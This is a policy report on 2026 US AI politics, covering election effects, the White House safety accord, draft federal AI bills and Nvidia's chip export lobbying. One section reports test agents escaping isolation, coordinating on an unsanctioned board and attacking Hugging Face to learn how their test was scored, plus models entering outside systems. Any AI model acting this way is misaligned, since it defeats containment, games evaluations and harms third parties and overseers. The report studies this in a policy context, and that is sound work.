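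Most voters still cared more about other issues. In a Blue Rose Research survey of over 6,000 people on 39 issues, AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but ranked only 29th. A candidate could therefore take an unpopular position on AI and lose few votes, unless an opponent tied it to something people noticed, such as their electricity bills.

### The votes on data centres

Gallup found that seven in ten Americans opposed building data centres in their own area. According to Stan, local voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures on November 3. Most of the measures were in places where the issue was already contentious, so the results do not represent the whole country, but they are consistent with Gallup's national figure.

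Elected officials were more divided by party on data centres than voters were on AI in general. Newsweek scored members of Congress from 1, for sceptics, to 5, for boosters. On data centres, Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97. This gap and Trump's decision to make the AI industry central to his economic programme help explain why the issue hurt Republicans more.

How much it hurt them is uncertain. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that anger over data centres helped fuel Democratic victories. NPR thought frustration with the cost of living and perceived corruption had defined the campaign. Both can be true, because voters could blame data centres for higher bills and see the industry's campaign money as corrupt. But a voter who opposes a data centre because of its noise and water use may have no opinion on whether frontier models should be tested,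 or by whom.

Candidates who were friendly to data centres did not always lose. In a Utah primary in June, the Republican congressman Blake Moore beat a state legislator who had criticised him over a large proposed data centre project. Moore had not directly opposed the project, but he said local communities should have a say in how it used water.

### Win rates and influence

By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates supported by Leading the Future had won their primaries, one had lost, and two had not yet had theirs. Public First's candidates had won everywhere except New York's 12th district. These win rates are weak evidence of the networks' influence, because the networks chose whom to support and could raise their rates by backing candidates who were already winning.

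In West Texas, for example, American Mission stayed out of the first round of Republican candidate Tom Sell's primary. After Sell finished with 40 percent, more than double any rival's share, the group spent about $579,000 on him in the opening weeks of the runoff. Backing favourites can distort a group's overall success rate, as Fairshake's 2026 results show. Fairshake advertised a rate of about 92 percent, but White found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

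Even when spending helps a candidate win, it may not change policy. Brian Roberts, who teaches government at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that the AI groups mostly aimed to "elect kindred spirits", who would have voted their way without the money. Spending is most likely to decide who gets elected in open primaries, because voters know little about the candidates and cannot rely on party labels. For instance, American Mission paid for nearly half of the advertising supporting Gober, who won the nomination.

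The money may have had influence despite the poor win rate. Ian Vandewalker, who studies money in politics at the Brennan Center, argued that legislators will probably listen to an industry that spends heavily and may fear angering it. A network can get a hearing even from a candidate who did not need its help. In Florida, Leading the Future pledged $5 million to support Byron Donalds, the Republican favourite for governor, while Public First ran advertisements praising his apparent opposition to federal preemption. Donalds then announced a federal bill to regulate data centres and signalled support for state AI protections that had failed to pass.

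To measure the money's influence properly, researchers would need to know which bills legislators weakened or never introduced because of it, and there is rarely a public record of those decisions.

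## September to December 2026: company leaders ask for rules and Trump responds

Seven weeks before the midterm elections, leaders of the biggest AI companies began publicly asking for tighter control of their own technology. They were reacting to incidents that summer in which AI models broke into other organisations' computers.

In the best-known incident, in July 2026, agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how OpenAI scored the test. Anthropic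 disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test and entered outside systems, and Meta also reported an incident, as Mascellino notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

Earlier in the year, officials had worried about what a hacker might do with a model like Mythos. The July break-ins came from a company's own test, with no hacker involved. Trump's June order on model review does little about such accidents, because it gives officials access to a model only shortly before the developer shares it with trusted partners. The break-ins also made it harder to call the danger "purely speculative", as the leaked draft of the December 2025 order had.

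### What Amodei, Altman and Musk asked for

Of the company leaders, Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked for the most. On September 12, he published a 3,800-word essay calling for slower development of AI. According to *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (Boak, 2026), his two reasons were the attack on Hugging Face and "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI". Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet and, without guardrails, do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

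Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that weekend that slowing down would be worth it, and wrote that competitive pressure did not justify "recklessness". But he asked less of the government, saying companies would need its help with "international coordination", which is a request for diplomacy more than for a US regulator.

Boak also names Elon Musk among the technology leaders who wanted more government oversight, but doesn't attribute a specific proposal to him. Musk's inclusion is surprising because he reportedly spoke to Trump just before Trump cancelled the May signing.

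A company that slows down alone may lose customers and staff to competitors, so it can sincerely want a rule that binds every company while also wanting to choose that rule.

Groups outside the industry asked for much more. On September 16, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations told Senate leaders in a letter that the government, "not AI companies", should set binding safety standards. They wanted mandatory independent audits and opposed any federal law that would replace strong state laws with weaker standards. The signatories included Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

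### September 14: the president as guardrail

Trump replied to the company leaders on social media on September 14. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the country already had one. He said a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres pleased only China, and in a second post told critics not to "kill the Golden Goose". He also took credit for stopping Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things.

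Trump was defending the power to act case by case and rejecting rules that would apply to every developer under any president. The Anthropic example shows that he was not arguing for leaving companies alone, since his administration had used a private letter in June to take two of Anthropic's models offline.

Trump had economic reasons to resist a slowdown. Boak notes that AI construction accounted for a large share of economic growth in Trump's second term, and that stocks slipped that morning at the prospect of less construction. Lobbying is a poor explanation for this refusal, since the heads of two leading AI companies had just asked for the slowdown.

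Vance told reporters that companies "begging the government to regulate them" felt "like a bit of a Trojan horse". He had voiced the same suspicion of large incumbents in 2025.

The refusal carried a political risk. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken from September 17 to 20, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought slowing AI development would be good (Reuters, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026).

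### The accord of September 29

Two weeks after his posts, Trump invited the executives to lunch at the White House with House Speaker Mike Johnson. Afterwards Trump took questions on the driveway for about half an hour, with the executives standing behind him, and announced that they had all signed a safety accord.

The company signatories were Amodei, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Trump also signed it. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined Biden's voluntary commitments in 2023, did not sign.

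Mascellino calls the two-page document the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using Trump's preferred term for AI. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Under it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
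2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. According to the document, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations."

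#### Enforcement

The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise" and promised to name an official to oversee the agreement (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026).

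When asked about misuse, Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would catch bad actors. Those agencies can pursue crimes and spies, but skipping an audit is not a crime. Duball points out that Trump did not mention the Federal Trade Commission. The FTC probably has the best claim of any federal agency to act against a signatory, because breaking a public promise can count as a deceptive practice.

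#### How much it adds

Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies already took some of the steps or had promised to take them. The accord is more specific than Biden's 2023 commitments about who inside a company must check the safety work. It also covers training, so in principle it applies to accidents like the one in July. But under Biden's agreement, companies promised to share information about risks with governments. According to Mascellino, the new accord has auditors report to the company's own board and does not require the results to be shown to officials or the public.

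On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the Hugging Face attack. According to Duball's summary of the story, executives had pushed for faster testing, which then went ahead without proper security checks. An independent board committee might have caught this. But the staff who raised concerns were also inside the company and were ignored, which is a reason to doubt internal checks.

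Outside experts disagreed about the accord. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with room for innovation. His colleague Robin Jia was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

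Amodei got no commitment to slow down. After the meeting he said that AI had "very real risks" and that the way to address them was "still under discussion". Zuckerberg described the accord as "a start". Altman did not attend, but told CNBC that day that OpenAI was "pacing our progress", which sometimes meant not training a model. The day before, the company had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns.

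Altman got a little more on international coordination. During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington the previous week, the US and China had agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Trump did not want to go much further and asked why he would "want to do anything" while the US was ahead.

Much of the lunch was about a different political problem, opposition to data centres. Trump said the companies had agreed to support local schools or help reduce energy costs, and predicted that data centres would become "very popular". Earlier that day he had promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI.

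### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. It is meant to coordinate federal work on AI so that the US keeps its lead, and to "protect the interests, and improve the lives, of all Americans", according to *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (AP via ABC News, 2026).

Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, describes the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, as heading it with him, while ABC News lists Ferguson as a member. The other members named in the two reports are:

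- Vice President Vance
- the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth
- the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management
- David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser

The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. It must consult AI companies, consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. It has 120 days, until about February 1, 2027, to complete a report that covers the risks and opportunities of AI and determines what the federal government is responsible for.

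Several members had already taken sides in the year's disputes. Hegseth and Michael were behind the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. Sacks had argued in May against even a voluntary review, but Bessent had led much of the response to Mythos. The membership is therefore not enough to predict a lenient report, though it may make Anthropic wary of the process.

The task force's main known action so far has been to set a deadline under the accord. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it gave frontier developers until December 31, 2026, to hire external safety auditors. The accord's third layer had previously been a general promise with no date. The federal deadline comes before Illinois's mandatory annual audits, which start in 2028. But Illinois has a law to enforce, while the accord sets no federal penalty for missing the deadline.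 The June action against Anthropic still gives developers a reason not to risk angering the administration.

### The November remarks

In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the US far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but added that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

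Trump's statements since September contradict each other if taken literally. On September 14 he said a strong president was the only guardrail AI needed, but by November he said he did not mind others.

He was more consistent about who should control them. He took credit for restraining Anthropic, signed the accord himself and had the task force report to him and Wiles. He or his staff could tighten or relax each of these arrangements without asking Congress. In both September and November he opposed general rules that would bind companies and that a later president would have to enforce. His condition about China repeated the reason he had given in May for cancelling the order on model review.

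This may overstate how much Trump planned. He signed a document that allows for future regulation, which he had no need to do if he firmly opposed all AI rules. He was also speaking to different audiences. The accord came five weeks before an election in which voters were worried about AI, while the November 19 speech was to foreign governments, whose rules for American technology companies his administration had opposed since Vance's speech in Paris. The safest conclusion is that Trump opposed a binding AI law throughout and had no fixed view on milder measures.

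### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic had meanwhile been showing members of Congress its own draft law. Politico obtained the confidential text and reported on it on October 16. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the main provisions. Anthropic confirmed the draft and said it reflected policies the company had promoted to federal and state lawmakers since June.

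Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators, whom the developers could pay, would periodically assess companies and their models. The evaluators would have 72 hours after an assessment to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department.

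Commerce would then need a court order to block the model. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) says the judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider the harm that blocking the model would do to its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

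The draft would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, but not child-safety laws. It would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or define what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits.

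Hashim, who favours strong rules, still thought the draft dealt with company security, containment failures and AI systems that do AI research better than the original FRONTIER Act, a House bill from July.

After the June letter, Anthropic had an obvious reason to want judges involved, and the draft would give it the statutory process it had asked for. But the court order requirement would protect every developer, including a reckless one, and a judge might take weeks to rule on a risk that the bill defines as imminent.

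Vance's "Trojan horse" suspicion therefore had some basis, at least for this text. Anthropic had publicly asked for a slowdown but was privately proposing a law that would remove the strictest state rules and make federal intervention difficult. Amodei's warnings may still have been sincere, since a company can fear both AI and the officials who would regulate it. After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the language on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

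### The three bills in Congress

Members of Congress had written stronger bills by early December. The oldest, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), grew out of the preemption draft that Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June. Obernolte introduced the bill on July 23 with co-sponsors including Trahan and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican.

The original bill set duties, such as risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, that varied with a developer's size. It also included uniform national standards to avoid differing state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Trahan's revised version no longer overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte is still in talks with her but has not formally joined the revised bill, perhaps because a single national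 standard was a main purpose of the original.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act. The sponsors of the third bill, the SAFE AI Act, released an outline on November 19 and a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. The table draws mainly on a comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
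|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (D) | Sen. Adam Schiff (D) | Reps. Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) and Don Beyer (D) |
| Regulator | New regulator in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department | New regulator in the Commerce Department, with powers for CAISI |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
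| Approval before release | No general licence, but the government could block dangerous models | Required | Models must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release |
| Liability | No special rule reported | No special rule reported | Developers liable for models' unintended actions against third parties |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

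All three bills would give the government the power to block models, which it now has to do by improvising with export law. They differ most in what developers must do before officials have any particular reason to worry. The FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, while the MONITOR Act requires approval for each advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's requirement as formalising the administration's current approach. That is partly right, because companies already fear releasing a model against the government's wishes, but Trump's June order explicitly states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

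The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that directly addresses the slowdown Amodei requested. It would let CAISI require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without people.

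It also responds most fully to the July attack, because government evaluators would test models before a company used them internally as well as before release. But the agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so rules for containing models during testing may matter as much as the tests.

#### Liability for autonomous models

The liability rule in the SAFE AI Act addresses a question courts already face. Duball, citing Wired, reports that a nonprofit and a law firm filed a class action against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. They argue that the attack broke a California law against computer intrusion and that OpenAI cannot use the agents' autonomy as a defense. The Los Angeles Times reports that California sued OpenAI separately on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

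If a statute made developers liable for unintended actions, victims would not have to rely on older laws written for human hackers. Developers could also benefit from clearer rules. Anthropic warned investors in its share prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it was unclear which laws might apply to harm from chatbots.

#### Where the companies stand

Neither *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) nor Hashim and colleagues' comparison records whether any company supports or opposes any of the three bills. The companies' earlier positions suggest where they might object.

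The revised FRONTIER Act is probably the easiest for them to accept. It relies on independent evaluators, as do Anthropic's draft and the Illinois law, which OpenAI endorsed when it was still a bill. But both companies would not get the single national standard they have sought, because states could still add stricter rules.

The MONITOR Act conflicts more clearly with Anthropic's draft, which makes officials prove their case to a judge. Under a licensing system, the developer must get approval first.

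The SAFE AI Act would require more than any company offered in the accord, under which developers hire their own auditors and accept no new liability. But its limits on capability growth match what Amodei and Altman said in September about the pace of AI development. In early December, Altman and Brockman called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future", a goal that the sponsors of all three bills could claim to share.

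#### Prospects

None of the bills was likely to pass in 2026. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that House committees had approved 11 AI bills by September 17, but none had reached the floor. In the Senate, John Kennedy was preparing a bill for an AI "kill switch", Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had a safety bill. Senators expected none of these to advance (Stanciuc, *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, 2026). Speaker Johnson said in September that AI's progress had made an earlier House report obsolete and that consensus was "elusive".

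Bills that have not passed expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, which should make hearings and committee votes easier to get, but they will still lack the 60 Senate votes that most bills need. If Trump vetoed a bill, even a House majority of 258 would need 32 Republicans to reach the two thirds required to override him. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, Maloy, and the other two bills have none.

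Maloy supports the bill partly because, she said, it "leaves room for Utah and other states" to set their own safeguards. Doug Fiefia had defended the same principle when the White House opposed his AI bill in Utah. Jacobs called the bill "a floor – not a ceiling". In June 2025 most Republican leaders had wanted to suspend state AI laws for ten years without any federal standard in return, so the bill marks a large change in what members of Congress propose, though not yet in what they pass.

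Hashim and colleagues consider timing the SAFE AI Act's main weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If Trump signed the bill in March 2027, they would start in September 2028. Amodei feared that a swarm of agents could take over the internet at least a year earlier.

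## Chip export controls, 2025 to 2026: Nvidia's campaign and its results

While AI developers argued over rules for their models, Nvidia tried to loosen an older federal AI regulation, the export controls on advanced chips. Since 2022, American companies have needed a licence to sell their most powerful AI chips to China.

The effect of lobbying is easier to follow in chip export controls than elsewhere in AI policy. Nvidia dominates the market for these chips and has said publicly what it wants, and the government either grants or refuses a licence. The dates of several of Huang's contacts with Trump are known, though most of what they said to each other remains private. Nvidia must also tell investors when a licence decision costs it a lot of money, and these disclosures give dates and amounts that lobbying reports leave out.

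### The diffusion rule

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which extended chip controls to most of the world. Anthropic's *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) describes three tiers of countries: close allies faced few restrictions, adversaries such as China faced strict ones, and most others could buy chips up to a cap. *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the cap at roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s did not count towards it.

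Nvidia called the rule a "regulatory morass" and said it would control technology already found in gaming computers and do nothing for security. The company also praised the first Trump administration's record and said it looked forward to a return to that administration's policies.

Anthropic took the opposite side, asking the Commerce Department in April 2025 to keep the rule and tighten it, partly by lowering the 1,700-chip threshold, because smugglers could split a large purchase into several small ones. It also asked for more enforcement money, citing smugglers who had hidden processors in fake baby bumps and packed them alongside live lobsters. Nvidia dismissed these stories as tall tales and accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI", as Fortune reported. Both companies were arguing for their own interests, since Nvidia wanted customers abroad and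 Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

In May 2025, shortly before companies had to start complying, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule. Nvidia had asked for this, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) also notes protests from the wider industry and US allies. The administration was also already cancelling Biden's AI policies. Commerce did not formally repeal most of the rule until November 2026, and until then companies could not be sure which parts still applied.

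### The H20 restriction and its reversal

The H20 is a weaker chip that Nvidia designed to sell in China within Biden's export limits. By spring 2025 the Trump administration had prepared to restrict it too. In early April Huang attended a dinner at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, that cost $1 million a head. *Trump administration backs off Nvidia's 'H20' chip crackdown after Mar-a-Lago dinner* (Feng and Allyn, 2025) reported on April 9 that the White House had put the plan on hold. Two unnamed sources said that officials had worked on the controls for months and that the change followed a promise by Nvidia to invest in US data centres.

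The reprieve hardly existed, although the story made the dinner famous as an example of bought access. According to Nvidia (2025), the government told the company that same day that it would need a licence to ship the H20 to China, so the officials who wanted controls had prevailed this time. The restriction became public on April 15. *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*, by Nellis and Freifeld, reported that it had no end date, that it also covered the MI308 made by Nvidia's rival AMD, and that the H20's fast connections had raised fears about Chinese supercomputers. Nvidia eventually recorded a loss of $4.5 billion on unsold chips and purchase commitments.

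Huang had more success in the summer of 2025. Finance Magnates' *How Jensen Huang Got Trump to Greenlight AI Chips for China*, which summarises a New York Times report, describes an effort to reach Trump through political intermediaries, financial advisers and former members of his administration. They argued that limited exports would help the US more than hurt it. In July the government said it would grant H20 licences after all.

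John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, raised objections to the decision with Commerce Secretary Lutnick. So did a group of security specialists that included Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. Lutnick tied the decision to a trade deal under which China would resume exporting rare-earth magnets, which American manufacturers badly needed. Huang's lobbying probably helped, but the trade talks gave Trump a separate reason to agree.

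### What the revenue share means in dollars

In August 2025 the administration added a condition that Nvidia and AMD pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China. Trump said he had asked Huang for 20 percent and that Huang had bargained him down.

Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20 chips in the three months to April 27, 2025, its last quarter of mostly unrestricted H20 sales. A 15 percent share of those sales would have given the government $690 million and left Nvidia $3.91 billion. At 25 percent, the rate Trump later set for a stronger chip, the government would have received $1.15 billion.

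Because the share comes out of revenue, it takes a larger percentage of profit. If the chips cost 40 percent of their price to make, Nvidia would have $2.76 billion left before other expenses. The 15 percent share would take a quarter of that, and the 25 percent share about 42 percent. Nvidia would still earn far more than with no sales. Fortune (2025) reported that the company's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that "every licensed sale we make will benefit the U.S. economy".

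The arrangement is hard to defend as a security measure. A payment to the US Treasury does not make a chip less useful to China's military, and there is little reason to require a licence for a chip that would not help that military. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* says governments traditionally changed export controls in response to threats, technology or an adversary's behaviour, and never used them to bargain. The payment also raises a constitutional problem, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

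The H20 deal brought in little money. Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the chip, and Nvidia's sales to customers with billing addresses in China fell to $2.8 billion in the quarter it reported that August, from $3.7 billion a year earlier.

### The H200 decision

Nvidia also wanted to sell China better chips. Blackwell, its newest generation at the time, was a possible topic at Trump's meeting with Xi Jinping in South Korea in October 2025. Secretary of State Marco Rubio was reportedly among the senior officials who advised against offering it. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had discussed chips but not the most advanced Blackwells.

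In December Trump settled on the H200, a chip one generation older. Approved Chinese customers could buy it if 25 percent of the proceeds went to the US, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). Trump called the payment a tariff, which may help with the constitutional problem. The government may tax imports, and it could collect the tariff when Nvidia's chips, mostly made in Taiwan, enter the US before going on to China. In January 2026 Commerce issued a rule allowing case-by-case licences for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips, subject to security and supply conditions.

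This was a much bigger concession than allowing sales of the H20. The H200 has more than six times the H20's processing performance, as measured under the export rules.

Congress passed up a chance to limit such sales that same month. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wanted the annual defence bill to include the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American buyers before selling to China. Anthropic supported the act, as did Microsoft, a large buyer of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia lobbied against it with the White House's backing, and negotiators removed it, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Banks later said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill, but lobbying reports cannot confirm the $5 million figure.

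Some members of Congress were already considering remote use of chips as well as sales. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*). The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) observed that reopening H200 sales the same month sent mixed signals about US goals.

Nvidia gained less from the decision than seemed likely at first. According to documents described in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026), the administration approved very large sales to Chinese companies. But by December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and had told investors to expect no revenue from China. It still earned $2.4 billion there in its latest quarter from less advanced chips.

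### Dependence against computing power

Huang mainly argues that controls help China's chip industry. If Chinese companies cannot buy from Nvidia, they will buy from domestic suppliers such as Huawei, whose products will improve with the extra money and experience. American companies would lose the Chinese market and later face a stronger rival elsewhere. If China keeps buying, its developers will go on writing software for American chips and the US will keep some leverage. Huang told senators in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that the US is "best served when the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology".

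Opponents reply that buyers can use the chips to train and run models immediately, while their dependence on American chips may never benefit the US. Anthropic argued in 2025 that computing power was the main US advantage. It predicted that by 2027 countries limited to older chips could pay ten times as much to train a model, and said Chinese developers such as DeepSeek already needed two to four times as much computing power to match American results. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the H200 decision to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

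The effect of Nvidia's sales to China depends on whether Chinese manufacturers can already sell every good chip they make. If they can't, each Nvidia sale takes business from them and slows their progress, as Huang says. If they can, Nvidia's sales add to China's total supply of chips. The continued smuggling of Nvidia chips suggests unmet demand, which supports the opponents of the sales.

Beijing's behaviour also weakens Huang's case. The Chinese government discouraged purchases of the H20 to avoid depending on Nvidia, so it is unlikely to stop building up domestic suppliers just because American chips are available. But Huang is right that controls have a drawback, since they guarantee those suppliers a market that Nvidia would otherwise compete for.

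### The rule of November 19, 2026

Chinese companies could use Nvidia chips without importing them by renting time on chips in Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand. The existing controls mostly did not stop this.

In November 2026, reports emerged that Huang had had a relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, and that US officials suspected her of links to Chinese intelligence. Investigators were examining whether chips had illegally reached China. Huang resigned, and days later the Commerce Department released a rule on remote access, which *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the first policy response to the scandal.

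The rule, in force since November 19, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. It also covers companies whose parent company is based there. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, equivalent to about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by spreading a Chinese customer's work across several sites.

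Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying buyers whose headquarters are in the US.

The rule mainly regulates the supply of chips, which is clearly an export. It therefore largely avoids the question, raised by Commerce's action against Anthropic's models in June, of whether remote use counts as an export. The deadline for existing data centres is harder to justify on that basis, because their chips have already arrived. Morrison Foerster calls some of the rule's claims about earlier arrangements contestable.

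Commerce was unusually careful to say who was responsible for the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it. Security officials therefore got a strict rule when Huang was out of office and unusually weak.

On November 22 Trump publicly called for Huang's return, and the next day Nvidia's board unanimously reinstated him after a short absence, according to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026). Trump said the attorney general had found no evidence of unlawful conduct. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Trump telephoned Huang twice during his absence and that Vice President Vance offered to have officials reassure the board. Administration officials spent a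 weekend planning the effort and attributed it to economic concerns, according to CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO*. Nvidia had lost more than $2 trillion in market value since October, so Trump had reasons unrelated to export policy to want Huang back.

### The defence bill

Trump's support did not protect Huang in Congress. Three chip measures entered the annual defence bill in July 2026, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). In September Nvidia and AMD lobbied the administration to remove or soften them (Mills, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, 2026). The same approach had worked against the GAIN AI Act a year earlier. But after the allegations about Huang, lawmakers and advocates told Reuters that the measures were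 more likely to pass (Reuters, *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026).

Faisal describes what each would do:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have Commerce require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips shipped abroad.
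- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chip-making machines from companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan, after giving their governments 150 days to align their own controls.

On December 3, Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach them, just before he questioned Huang in public. Scott said of chips reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of putting profit ahead of national security.

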